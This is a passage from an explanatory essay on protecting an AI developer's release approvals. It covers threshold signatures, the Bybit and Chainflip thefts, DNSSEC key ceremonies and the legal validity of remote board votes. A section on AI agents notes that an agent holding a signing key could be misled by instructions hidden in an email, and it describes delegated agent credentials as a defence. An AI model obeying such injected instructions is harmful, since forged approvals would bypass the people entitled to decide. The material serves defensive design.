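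If tokens are easy to cancel, an attacker could falsely report several as lost and prevent the committee from deciding anything. The secretary should therefore treat a run of such reports as a possible attack.

Each member can avoid most of these requests by enrolling two tokens on the first day and keeping one in a safe. The spare could also be stolen, but a thief would have to get to the safe, whereas an impostor can call the help desk from anywhere.

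### Splitting one key among several people

If only the chair holds the key, a thief who steals it can forge a decision, and losing the token that stores it can block one. A threshold, or *k*-of-*n*, rule requires any *k* of *n* named people to approve. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, discusses a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. Padlocks would require 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, so Shamir used a curve instead.

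If the rule requires two people out of three, the curve is a straight line. The secret is the line's height at x = 0, and each person receives a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two of these points determine the line, but one is not enough because lines in many directions pass through it.

Suppose the secret is 7. The calculation uses arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after division by 11. The person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, here 3, so the line is

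*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* mod 11.

- The first share is *f*(1) = 10.
- The second share is *f*(2) = 13, which leaves 2.
- The third share is *f*(3) = 16, which leaves 5.

The holders of the first two shares can recover the secret by extending their line back to zero. On a straight line, *f*(0) = 2*f*(1) − *f*(2), which here is 2 × 10 − 2 = 18. Dividing 18 by 11 leaves a remainder of 7, which is the secret. The other two pairs of shares give the same answer with different weights.

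Someone who knows only the first share, 10, learns nothing about the secret. Each of the eleven possible secrets has exactly one slope that gives a first share of 10, and the slope was chosen at random, so all eleven fit the share equally well. More computing power can't narrow them down. If the rule requires three shares, a parabola replaces the line, because a parabola takes three points to determine. Higher thresholds use more complicated curves. Real keys use numbers far larger than 11.

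Shamir also showed how to replace the shares without changing the secret, by choosing a new curve through the same starting point. With a slope of 5, the shares become 1, 6 and 0. A thief who stole the first share last year (10) and the second share today (6) computes 2 × 10 − 6 = 14, which leaves 3, the wrong secret. Replacing the shares is useful when a member leaves, but only a new key removes the risk that enough old shares will be combined. On a 3-of-5 committee, for example, three departed members who all kept shares from the same year could rebuild the old key.

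### Signing without rebuilding the key

Shamir imagined a cheque-signing machine that would accept any three executives' magnetic cards, rebuild the company's key, sign the cheque and then destroy the key. While the key exists, anyone who controls the machine can copy it and later sign cheques without the executives.

With a threshold signature, devices can sign without assembling the full key, because each uses only its own share. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a scheme with two rounds. In the first, each participating device picks fresh random numbers and publishes values derived from them. In the second, each device receives the text, computes its part of the signature and sends it to a coordinator, which adds the parts together.

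The small example shows why this works. When one person signs with the key 7, the signature is a random number plus 7 times a "challenge", which is a number computed partly from the text. Suppose the challenge is 4.

- The first device has the share 10 and the weight 2. It picks the random number 5 and sends 4 × 2 × 10 + 5 = 85, which leaves 8.
- The second device has the share 2 and the weight −1. It picks the random number 9 and sends 4 × (−1) × 2 + 9 = 1.
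- The coordinator adds 8 and 1 to get 9.

A single signer with the key 7 and the random number 5 + 9 would have computed 4 × 7 + 14 = 42, which also leaves 9. The devices have produced the same signature although neither ever held the 7, and the random numbers hide their shares from the coordinator. (FROST uses two random numbers per device, which blocks a forgery attack on simpler versions.)

The engineer checks the combined signature with one public key for the whole committee. The signature looks like one person's and doesn't reveal which members took part, so a company that wants to know has to log their contributions. Alternatively, each member can sign separately with their own key, and the release system can count the signatures. That is simpler, leaves a clearer record, and is probably the better choice for a committee of five.

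Someone still has to create the shares. If one trusted dealer does so, that dealer briefly knows the whole key and must delete it, which is one reason the custodians of the domain name system's root key work in front of witnesses. The members' devices can instead generate the key jointly, so that it never exists in one place. But Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) describes a flaw in several implementations of this procedure that let one dishonest participant secretly raise the threshold. A committee that believed it needed three signers could then find that three could no longer produce a valid signature.

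FROST is also not designed to withstand quantum computers. This matters little for tonight's release but more for a key that must stay secure for decades.

### A committee of three out of five

Suppose that an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each member's approval, by stealing a token or deceiving the member, and that these risks are independent. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a forged decision passes if at least three approvals are compromised:

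10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

This is about forty times safer than relying on one member. The rule also allows for absences, because if each member is reachable 90% of the time, at least three are reachable 99.1% of the time.

A 1% chance of a weakness shared by all five members, such as a help desk that can replace any of their tokens, raises the risk to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012, or about 1.1%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared weakness. The table shows the results for a committee of five at each threshold.

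| Approvals needed | Forged decision passes, independent risks only | Forged decision passes, with a 1% shared weakness | Enough members reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 23.4% | 99.999% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 99.95% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 91.9% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 59.0% |

Requiring four approvals instead of three brings hardly any gain in the third column, although the gain in the second column looks large. Requiring a fourth would also leave the committee unable to act about 8% of the time instead of 1%. The company would do better to reduce the shared weakness.

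A 3-of-5 rule also makes it easier to be strict about replacing lost tokens. If the chair loses a token, at least three of the other four members are reachable 94.8% of the time, so the chair can wait a week to enrol a new one in person.

The signing rule doesn't automatically match the committee's voting rule. In the running example, three members must attend and a majority of the votes cast must be in favour, so two votes can approve a release. The software would also accept three signatures that the secretary collected one by one without a meeting. One solution is for three people who attended to sign a record of the meeting, including anyone who voted against. The record should state that signing only confirms what the committee decided, so that a dissenter can sign honestly. A dissenter who refuses to sign could still hold up a valid decision, so the rules need to set out in advance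 what happens in that case.

### When many signers share one weakness

Chainflip, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies, protected its funds with a key split among 150 computers called validators. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that any 100 of them could sign and that the key changed every three days. If each validator had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of at least 100 being compromised would be less than one in 10⁹⁰.

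On 21 November 2026, a thief took about $12.6 million with valid signatures. According to Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, which draws on Chainflip's own report, the attacker registered a new validator and could connect to the existing ones before gaining any right to sign. Chainflip believes the attacker then exploited a flaw in the validator software's networking library to extract the key shares from the machines. The company is still investigating, but if its account is right, a single flaw let the attacker past what should have been a hundred separate obstacles.

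The response also shows that revoking a key may not stop its misuse. Chainflip replaced the key by 08:21, but the old one still controlled the last 10.5 bitcoin, and the thief used it to take them at 11:24. An automated monitor had sent a warning at 06:49, before the theft of the other cryptocurrencies at about 07:11, but nobody acted on it until 07:41. The monitor was still on trial and had a history of false alarms.

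The signing protocol itself can be the shared weakness. In May 2026, THORChain, a similar exchange network, lost about $10 million from one vault to an attack on its threshold signing process. Blockworks traces the theft to one of the network's more than 100 nodes. THORChain vaults that used a different signature scheme were not exposed.

More rigorous mathematics would not necessarily have prevented such losses. Narula (2026) traced a theft from the Liquid cryptocurrency network to a bug in a cache, where software keeps earlier results for reuse. Proving the cryptographic code correct would not have caught the bug, because it was in the surrounding software.

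### The Bybit theft

The attacker apparently took the keys at Chainflip, but the signers at Bybit, another cryptocurrency exchange, kept theirs and used them as the attackers wanted. Bybit lost about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025 in a theft that the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes to North Korea.

The money was in a "cold" wallet, which Bybit used for storage and not for daily payments. The wallet was a program on the Ethereum network, and it would move funds only with signatures from three authorised people. They reviewed and approved transfers on a website run by another company, Safe. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed the attack from the altered website code, and CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack* describes how it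 began:

1. The attackers compromised a Safe developer's laptop. They used login sessions that were already open to get past the company's multi-factor authentication.
2. They altered a script on Safe's website. It worked normally for everybody except Bybit's signers.
3. When a Bybit signer approved what looked like a routine transfer, the script swapped in a different transaction just before the signer's device signed it.
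4. The script then put the original details back, so the next signer would also see the expected transfer.
5. Once they had three signatures, the attackers submitted the transaction themselves. It replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one of their own, and they emptied it.

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said afterwards that all the signers had seen the correct address. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that investigators, in their interim findings, placed the compromise at Safe and found none in Bybit's own infrastructure.

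The signers were the right people, had the authority to move the money and used their own keys. Only integrity failed, because the transaction they signed was not the one they had agreed to. Two more signers using the same website would have added almost no protection, because they would have seen the same false page.

The signers' hardware devices were the only place they might have noticed the fraud. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved the transaction without checking its full details there. But Rivas and colleagues show that those details would have helped them little. Some devices would have displayed long strings of letters and digits, along with a field that had changed from 0 to 1. The 1 allowed another program to act with the wallet's powers. Other devices could not have displayed the contents at all. In January, Bybit had also sent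 a legitimate transaction with a 1 in that field, so even a careful signer might have approved this one.

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) places the Bybit theft in a pattern with earlier thefts from WazirX ($230 million) and Radiant Capital ($50 million), in which attackers also targeted people and procedures instead of flaws in the code.

Bybit's loss was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until October 2026, when Binance lost about $6.3 billion, according to Poireault's *Binance Hit by Record-Breaking $6.3bn Hack in Largest Crypto Heist* (2026). Donnelly, an analyst writing the day after the theft, argues in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (2026) that nobody stole Binance's keys and that its automated systems signed the attacker's transactions. A day later, EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated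 $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026) reported that Binance had not established how the breach happened. If Donnelly is right, Binance's systems acted as what Connolly and colleagues call a "signing oracle", a signer that will sign any message it receives. Connolly and colleagues recommend that every participant check a message's content before contributing to its signature.

### Independent displays and reading back

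Members have to see the text on the device that signs it, or on a screen that doesn't depend on the system that prepared it. Reading the text aloud to each other helps only if they read from that device. If Bybit's three signers had read the web page to one another, they would have agreed on every word and still missed the fraud.

A safety committee has an easier task than Bybit, because its decisions can be short and in plain English. A release approval needs a model version, an audience, a date and any conditions. If the committee always uses a form with those fields, a small screen can show all of them. Bybit's wallet had many more functions than it needed, and Rivas and colleagues conclude that a simpler one could have shown its signers a readable transaction.

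For a longer resolution, members can compare digests. The secretary computes the digest from the approved minutes on a computer that stays offline, and each member checks that their token shows the same value. They need to compare the whole value, because an attacker can generate variations of a false text until one matches the first eight characters. This takes about four billion attempts on average, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

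Using separate systems reduces the shared weakness. Suppose each system for displaying and signing resolutions has its own 1% chance of being under an attacker's control, and the members' individual risks stay at 5%. With all five members on one system, a forged decision passes about 1.1% of the time. If two members use one system, two use another and the fifth uses a third, the figure falls to about 0.44%. With five separate systems, it is about 0.19%. Most companies won't maintain five, but three different combinations of laptop, software and token are realistic.

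The release system can also run its own checks after the signatures arrive. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service testing each transaction against fixed rules might have stopped the Bybit theft. A similar service at the developer could reject any resolution that names a model version the testing team has not registered, or that asks for something other than a release. The service must read the signed text directly, and a different team should run it. It would catch a substituted resolution even if every member missed the change.

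### AI agents that act for an officer

An AI agent is a program that can read messages, use other software and carry out tasks without supervision. A busy chair might give one access to their mailbox and signing key so that it can handle routine approvals. The engineer then cannot tell the chair's decisions from the agent's, because both carry the same signature. Anyone who can mislead the agent, for instance with instructions hidden in an email, may be able to get that signature without contacting the chair.

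South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose giving an AI agent its own credential. Anyone dealing with the agent should be able to verify that it is an AI, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action in question. They compare this to giving a calendar application permission to read someone's appointments, but argue that agents need more care because they are more autonomous and capable.

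Payment companies have begun to build such systems. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol in which the user signs a "mandate" tied by a digest to the contents of a transaction, so an agent can't use it for a different purchase. Other researchers have added a rule that each mandate works only once, which prevents replay.

A mandate from the chair shows what the chair permitted, but the chair may have had no right to permit it. *Provable Authority* addresses this with a system that checks agents against the same official record of powers that governs human delegates. Before each action, the system confirms that the record is current and that the action is within the delegate's limits, and only then issues a single-use credential. It also reserves the amount in advance, so if an agent with £6,000 left to spend attempts two £5,000 payments at the same moment, only one goes through.

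Agents can also pass tasks to other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of this work, describes credentials whose permissions can be narrowed at each step but never widened. An agent that may read the committee's papers could let another agent read one of them, but could not let it approve anything. However, the survey notes that a model may be choosing the initial scope, and the cryptography will preserve that scope even if it is too broad. Revocation also becomes harder. One design in the survey records permissions as a network of links, and an agent that serves several people keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of permission remains valid.

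These designs can establish who gave an agent which powers, but not whether the agent understood its instructions or was deceived. The chair's own signature has the same limitation with respect to the chair. If the committee's rules require members to deliberate and vote in person, an agent cannot vote, even if it is perfectly authenticated.

AI agents could weaken a committee even without access to a signing key. If all five members rely on the same assistant's summary of a resolution when they sign, a single error or act of tampering could mislead every signer, as tampering with Safe's website did at Bybit. Members can use an assistant to find the difficult passages, but each should read the operative text on the signing device.

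The agent could draft resolutions, check signatures and remind members to respond, but a person should have to press a button on the token to sign. Halting a model could be an exception. The developer might give an agent a separate credential that can only stop a model, so that an attacker who deceived the agent could cause only a brief interruption. To prevent repeated false stops, a person could be required to review each halt before the agent can make another.

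## Signing ceremonies with witnesses and a script

A threshold signature shows that enough keys were used but, as at Bybit, not whether the signers saw what they were signing. A signing ceremony is a session for making or using a critical key. It supplements the threshold with witnesses, a script fixed in advance, a room with controlled entry, and a public record that outsiders can check.

The script lets a witness who knows no cryptography notice and object when the operator types a command that isn't on the page. The key works only in that room, so an impostor has to turn up in person among people who may know the real officer, and a voice clone or face swap won't help. People who were absent can check the record for mistakes afterwards.

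### What the root key protects

The best-documented signing ceremonies protect the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns a name such as example.org into a computer's numerical address. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that the system's designers did not make it secure, so an attacker could answer a query with a false address and send someone to a copy of their bank's website. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the answers. Resolvers, the programs that look up names, check a chain of signatures starting at the root zone, the top of the directory.

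Different organisations hold the root zone's two keys. Verisign, an American company, uses the zone signing key to sign the root's records. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), run by an affiliate of the non-profit ICANN, holds the key signing key and uses it only to sign the current set of root keys. Resolvers store the public half of IANA's key as their starting point, or "trust anchor", according to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. Someone who could secretly use the private half could sign a false zone signing key and then forge the address of any website for users whose traffic they could intercept.

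IANA uses the key at four ceremonies a year, alternating between El Segundo in California and Culpeper in Virginia. Each ceremony produces signatures for the coming quarter, which IANA divides into nine slots of about ten days. A signature is valid for 21 days, so a copied one soon becomes useless. A short expiry date would also suit a committee's approvals.

### Who holds what

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides access so that nobody can reach the key alone. IANA's *Policies and Procedures* lists a March 2024 revision, so some details may have changed.

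| Role | What the person holds or does | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | Carries out most steps and holds the guard key, which every officer's deposit box needs | May enter the ceremony room only with an internal witness |
| Internal witness | Watches the administrator and records departures from the script | May enter the safe room only with the administrator |
| Two safe controllers | Each know the combination of one safe | Need an escort throughout |
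| Crypto officers | Each hold the second key to one deposit box, which contains their smart cards | Need an escort, and cannot open the box without the guard key |
| System administrator | Holds the codes for programming the alarm and door systems | May enter the safe room only with the administrator and a witness |

The signing key is inside a hardware security module, a device that computes signatures without releasing the key. Activating the module takes three of the site's seven crypto officers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the officers to come from separate organisations with no affiliation to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. The officers are volunteers from the technical community and are not contractually required to attend.

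The same policy sets the PIN for every smart card to 11223344 and publishes it. The security doesn't depend on the PIN, because a thief would still have to get three cards out of a locked box, inside a safe, inside a guarded room, without anybody noticing. A secret PIN would also add the risk that an officer forgets it.

Seven more volunteers each keep a share of the key that encrypts the backups, and any five can rebuild it. Every year they have to prove that they still have their shares. A safety committee could run the same yearly check on its members' tokens, including the spares, which may otherwise lie in a safe for years before anyone notices that one is missing.

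### Ceremony 62

On 31 March 2026, Foley (2026), who manages IANA's cryptographic keys, announced a ceremony for 12 August in El Segundo and reserved 13 August as a backup. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), the ceremony's purposes are to sign Verisign's key for the last quarter of 2026 and to destroy two old hardware security modules.

IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* lists a minimum attendance of about 13 people for a key ceremony, including an outside auditor and a representative of Verisign. IANA tries to have a fourth crypto officer present in case one of the others can't continue. Members of the public and journalists can attend as witnesses.

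Under IANA's procedure, the administrator and an internal witness enter the ceremony room together. They escort the safe controllers into the safe room, a cage reachable only through the ceremony room. One controller opens the safe containing the hardware security modules, and the other opens the safe containing the deposit boxes. Each crypto officer opens their own box with the administrator and takes out the smart cards.

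The cards and equipment are in tamper-evident bags, which show damage if anyone opens them. Each bag has a serial number, because an intruder could otherwise open it and seal the contents in a new one. In the *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2012) from Packet Clearing House, another operator that signs DNS records, the administrator reads each number aloud and compares it with the one in the previous ceremony's record. The script reprints the earlier numbers for convenience.

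The computer that runs the signing software stays offline, and files go in and out on portable media. IANA publishes the computer's operating system with its digest, so outsiders can check their copy against it. In Packet Clearing House's ceremony, the administrator also shows everyone that the laptop has no internal storage.

An attacker's obvious move would be to replace Verisign's request, the file containing the public keys to be signed. IANA's procedure allows two checks during the ceremony. The software can verify a chain of proof from the previous quarter's request, or a Verisign representative can read the digest aloud, in person or over a loudspeaker telephone. The representative must be "known to the participants".

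The software's check doesn't depend on a voice. A voice clone is most dangerous when the chain of proof is missing, because staff may then override the software after confirming the request with a known source by telephone, fax or another separate channel. Requiring the representative to come in person would be safer in that situation.

Once the request has passed, three officers use their cards to activate the hardware security module, and they must stay while it is active. The module signs the keys, the administrator copies the result to portable media, and the module is then deactivated. At Ceremony 62, four signings were logged between 22:01 and 22:17 UTC. The ceremony was scheduled to start at 20:00, so the 16 minutes of signing came after about two hours of opening, checking and reading aloud.

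If something goes wrong, the administrator decides what to do after consulting the internal witness, and the witness records the exception in the script. IANA treats every exception as an incident. Before anyone leaves, staff put the equipment and cards into signed, sealed bags and return them to the safes.

IANA then publishes both the planned script and the copy annotated during the ceremony, so readers can compare them. For Ceremony 62 it also posted footage from three cameras, the computer's logs and a photograph certifying that the old modules' critical parts were destroyed. A few recorded exceptions in an annotated script are reassuring, because a witness who never records any may not be paying attention.

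Footage is weaker evidence than it was when the ceremonies began, because whoever controls the archive could now alter it. IANA also broadcasts the ceremony live, so outsiders can keep their own recordings, and the outside witnesses can contradict a false version. An institution that can't broadcast its sessions could give the witnesses a cryptographic hash of the raw recording before they leave the building.

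### When a safe won't open or nobody can travel

In February 2020, a safe at El Segundo would not open, so ICANN postponed that quarter's ceremony for several days while a locksmith drilled into the safe. Under the 2022 procedure, the administrator runs a forced opening as a separate ceremony, with an internal witness present. They have the safe forced open, check its contents, update the log and have the lock repaired. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) includes a separate script and film for maintenance on a safe in April 2026.

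A delay of a few days was tolerable because the schedule has slack. IANA must hold each ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter it covers starts. Ceremony 62 took place 50 days before 1 October, so IANA could have held it up to 17 days later without breaking the rule.

The pandemic caused a harder problem because the crypto officers couldn't travel. ICANN says it temporarily had to hold ceremonies with remote-only attendance. According to a timeline presented at NOG.FI, a forum for Finnish network operators, face-to-face ceremonies resumed in 2022.

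IANA revised its emergency rules on 7 April 2020, adding a scenario for signing further ahead than usual. The current version, *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), covers officers who can't attend. If time allows, they send their box keys to IANA by a traceable route, such as by courier in tamper-evident packaging. Otherwise, staff can drill the boxes open. Staff film the event and prepare signed statements about it. If the trouble looks likely to last, IANA can sign for additional quarters at one ceremony and hold the extra signatures until Verisign needs them. Executives at both organisations must approve this.

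These rules keep the internet's directory working, but they weaken the three-officer control while they apply. An officer who has mailed a key to California can watch over video but can't refuse to turn the key, and may not know if the video shows a false scene. An attacker who wanted to avoid the officers would therefore benefit from creating an emergency that keeps them away.

Even in normal times, the officers' keys can't physically stop IANA's own staff. An administrator, an internal witness and the two safe controllers could together reach both safes and drill the boxes, and the PIN is public. They would leave damaged boxes, torn bags and entry records for the officers and auditor to find. IANA seems to accept this, since its policy describes *undetected* theft, tampering or unauthorised use as "completely unacceptable". A safety committee should decide in advance whether detection is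 enough. ICANN may be able to replace the root key after detecting misuse, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public.

### The key change of October 2026

Replacing the root key, called a rollover, risks false rejection on a very large scale. A resolver that checks signatures but doesn't have the new public key will reject genuine answers, and its users will lose access to much of the internet.

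ICANN had replaced the root key only once before. ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) attributes the postponement of that first rollover, from October 2017 to October 2018, to "confusing signals" in the root server system. According to the NOG.FI timeline, the pandemic then stopped preparations for a second rollover in 2021. IANA generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it when the hardware that held it reached end of life. It generated the present key in 2024 and published it in January 2025, 21 months before first use, to give resolvers time to add it to their trusted keys. Before the change, ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers sending data had done so.

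The new key took over on 11 October 2026 at 14:00 UTC. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement, made four days after the change, that it had gone to plan. ICANN had also received reports that some systems were affected, and was assessing them. The old key is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027.

In August, IANA had already made the signatures for the quarter's second slot, which started on 11 October, so no ceremony took place that day. Going by the names of the four logs from Ceremony 62, one signing moved the rollover forward, one extended the existing phase and two were for backing out. Verisign could therefore publish whichever version circumstances required. Under IANA's procedure, staff can postpone or reverse any stage of a rollover until they revoke the old key.

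A developer could plan a large release in the same way, with the stages it can undo before the one it can't. But the committee shouldn't copy IANA's practice of signing alternatives in advance. IANA's spare signatures covered technical outcomes that both organisations had planned for. If the committee signed an approval before deciding to give it, someone could send it and it would pass as a genuine decision.

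### Certificate authorities and smaller ceremonies

Certification authorities also hold ceremonies when they create their root keys. The CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets the rules for authorities that web browsers trust, requires a written script. A qualified auditor has to witness the ceremony or a video of it and report whether the authority followed its own procedures.

TÜVIT's *Key Ceremony Report* (2026) covers a set of key ceremonies at SwissSign, a Swiss certificate authority. SwissSign generated its root key on 19 May 2022, issued the root certificate on 8 June and completed the remaining keys and certificates by 29 June. TÜVIT's auditors examined the script and attested to the process. This is less open than IANA's method because outsiders can read the auditors' conclusions but have no footage to check. It may be more realistic for a committee whose business is confidential.

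Ceremonies can also be very small. The CCAT telescope project's data centre at the University of Cologne held one with two people in April 2026. Under its *Offline Root Ceremony Playbook*, the witness reads each command aloud before the operator runs it, and the operator confirms the output line by line. Neither may skip, reorder or improvise a step. If an opening check fails, they stop and plan again.

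According to CCAT's *Lessons learned* (2026), the staff's first plan called for swapping two hardware devices seven times, and each swap was a chance to plug in the wrong one. They regrouped the steps and cut the swaps to two. They also limited reading aloud to information that isn't secret, a restriction that is easy to overlook when the rule is to read everything and a recorder is running.

Two colleagues provide much less assurance than 13 people from several organisations, because they may have the same manager and both want to finish early. They can still catch each other's mistakes, which are probably a bigger danger to a telescope project than a conspiracy.

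### Which decisions justify a ceremony

One root key ceremony in May 2022 took 14 people six hours and had a 54-page script, according to slides by Ondřej Filip. That is 84 person-hours, not counting travel and preparation. This much effort makes sense for an act that is rare, can be planned, and can't be undone.

Most of the safety committee's ten releases a year fail the last of these tests, because the developer can switch the model off again. Signatures, a callback and an overnight hold are enough for those releases. Publishing a model's weights passes all three tests and may happen once or twice a year. An emergency stop can't wait for a ceremony.

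A more fundamental difference between signing a root key and approving a release is that witnesses can't check whether the release decision is right. When IANA's participants compare two digests, any witness can see whether they match. When a committee judges whether a model is safe enough, a witness can confirm only how the decision was made, for example that four members voted in favour and one against, on a particular text, after proper notice. If all five misread the test results, the ceremony will record their decision accurately but won't catch the mistake.

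The ceremony may even make a bad decision harder to question. BTW Media's *DNSSEC Key Rollover and the Governance of Irreversible Mistakes*, an opinion piece, warns that "ritual can imitate control". Five people who have travelled to a guarded room, with a lawyer watching and a script that ends in three signatures, will find it awkward to vote no. The script therefore needs endings for refusal and adjournment that are as complete as the one for approval. The secretary should also keep the launch team out of the room, because they are waiting to release the model and their presence would add to the pressure.

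### A ceremony for a committee of five

The committee can keep the useful parts of IANA's method and fit them into an afternoon. The ceremony needs at least three committee members, the secretary, an internal witness who is not on the release team, and an external witness, such as an auditor, whom the committee should choose itself. The sequence below is a sketch that each company would have to adapt to its own rules.

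1. A week ahead, the secretary sends the members notice, the draft resolution, the test results and the script. The testing team confirms that the model version in the draft is the one it examined.
2. The members arrive in person. The outside witness compares each face with the photograph and passport details from enrolment, and the members sign in with the time. Telephones stay outside.
3. The secretary takes the offline signing computer from its bag, reads out the bag's number, and the internal witness compares it with the last session's record.
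4. The members debate in private, for as long as they want, with no recording. The witnesses return for the vote, and the camera starts.
5. The secretary enters the result in the standard form. A member who didn't draft it reads the text aloud from the signing computer, while the others follow on paper copies that they brought with them.
6. Each member checks the text on their own token, or the whole digest if the text is too long for its screen.
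7. Three members who attended sign the record of the meeting, including anyone who voted against.
8. The witnesses write down every departure from the script and the time it happened, and sign each page. Either can stop the session, and the secretary can't overrule them.
9. The secretary carries the signed file to the release system. The engineer verifies the signatures there, checks the version and waits until the next morning before publishing anything.

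If only a ceremony can approve the publication of weights under the rules, a call can't approve it, whoever is speaking. The engineer who received the call at 22:00 can look for the signed record and leave the weights unpublished if there isn't one.

The session would take eight people three hours each, plus perhaps two days of preparation, which is much less work than building and testing a model. Getting everybody to one place is harder, and members will ask to join by video. Allowing this would lose the protection of meeting in person, because the others would again have to judge whether a face on a screen is genuine. The company could instead set up a second room abroad with its own witness, signing computer and script, or postpone the session. IANA's reserved day is an easy precaution for the committee to copy.

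The script should also say what happens if a token fails, a witness is ill or the digests don't match. If the digests don't match, the session has to end without a signature, even if the cause is probably a stray space in the file. An attacker who had changed the text would want staff to improvise a fix under time pressure. The secretary can find the cause afterwards and bring the members back on the reserved day.

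A rehearsal with a deliberate fault would show whether the witnesses are paying attention. The secretary might change one word of a practice resolution, or put the computer in a bag with the wrong number, and see whether they stop the session. If they don't, they are probably following the script as a formality, like the nurses who signed for second checks they had not really made.

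## When a remote board decision is legally valid

A board can make a legally valid decision with far less effort than a signing ceremony takes. Company law has detailed rules on how many directors must take part and how they vote, but very few on verifying their identities.

### Meetings in Delaware

Many large American companies, including some leading AI developers, are incorporated in Delaware. Under Section 141 of the state's General Corporation Law (Delaware Code, *Directors and Officers*), a quorum is by default a majority of all board seats, and a proposal passes if a majority of the directors present vote for it. Directors may join by telephone or video, which counts as attending in person, if everyone in the meeting "can hear each other". The law professor Stephen Bainbridge concludes that a board therefore can't meet by text message alone (reported in Pileggi 2024, *Professor Bainbridge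 on Board Meetings via Electronic Communication*).

The section doesn't require anyone to check that a voice on the call belongs to a director. The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* does require a company that lets shareholders vote remotely to take "reasonable measures to verify" that each is a shareholder or holds a shareholder's proxy. The rule is probably stricter for shareholders because most of them are strangers to the company, while directors know one another. But directors who identify each other by voice now have weaker evidence, because voices can be cloned.

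Vice Chancellor Laster (2020), in *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley*, cites old Delaware rulings that a director may not act by proxy, because the other directors are entitled to that person's own judgement. Directors must also be human. If a director sent an AI avatar of themselves to vote, the vote would probably not count, even if the director had approved every word beforehand. No court appears to have ruled on this.

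### Written consents and electronic signatures

A Delaware board can act without a meeting if every director consents in writing or by electronic transmission. A director can set a consent to take effect up to 60 days later and can revoke it before then, so someone holding the signed consents still has to check that they are all in force.

Enough directors must also sign to form a quorum. In the case before Laster, George Farley was the only remaining director on a three-seat board when he signed consents to issue himself 25 million shares. The consents were unanimous but invalid, because a quorum required two directors.

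Under Section 116 of the Delaware Code, a signature can be any electronic symbol or process that a person attaches to a document intending to sign it, so a typed name is enough. If an intruder types the director's name, the document looks the same even though the director has not signed it.

Written consents are in one respect easier to invalidate than votes at meetings, because they must be unanimous. If four of five directors sign and an intruder forges the fifth signature, the board has not acted, even though a large majority agreed.

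Delaware courts have dealt with forged documents more often than with impersonation. The Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Section 225 Action Fails Based on Fraudulent Corporate Documents* (2026) describes the case of Berg, a businessman who relied on two written consents he had prepared himself, which purported to remove two directors and leave him as the only one. The court found that he had presented fabricated documents and had not proved that he owned stock, so the consents were invalid. It ordered him to pay half of the other side's legal fees. Even on an expedited schedule, the ruling came seven months after he sued, which is too slow for an engineer who must decide the same night whether to act on a board decision.

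European Union law distinguishes between stronger and weaker signatures. Its 2014 regulation on electronic identification, known as eIDAS, has three grades:

- A simple electronic signature is any electronic data that someone uses to sign, such as a typed name.
- An advanced signature identifies the signer, is linked only to them and reveals later changes to the text. The signer must be able to keep the means of signing under their sole control.
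- A qualified signature is an advanced signature made with a certified device. It also needs a certificate from a supervised provider that has checked the signer's identity.

A court may not reject any of these just because it is electronic, but only a qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one throughout the EU. The regulation contains no express presumption about who made a qualified signature, although people often say it does. It does contain express presumptions for several related tools. For example, a qualified seal, which an organisation applies in its own name, creates a presumption that the data is intact and came from that organisation. A qualified registered delivery service creates a presumption that the identified sender sent the data and the identified addressee received it.

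National law determines how strongly a court presumes that the named person made a qualified signature. In Germany, someone who disputes such a signature has to point to facts that raise serious doubt about it. A chair might be able to do this if their token was stolen, but simply denying that they signed would not be enough.

### Directors' duties in the United Kingdom

British private companies can be even less formal. Under the model articles, the default rules for companies that don't write their own, directors are in a meeting if each can communicate information and opinions to the others by any means, so a group chat may be enough. The default quorum is two directors.

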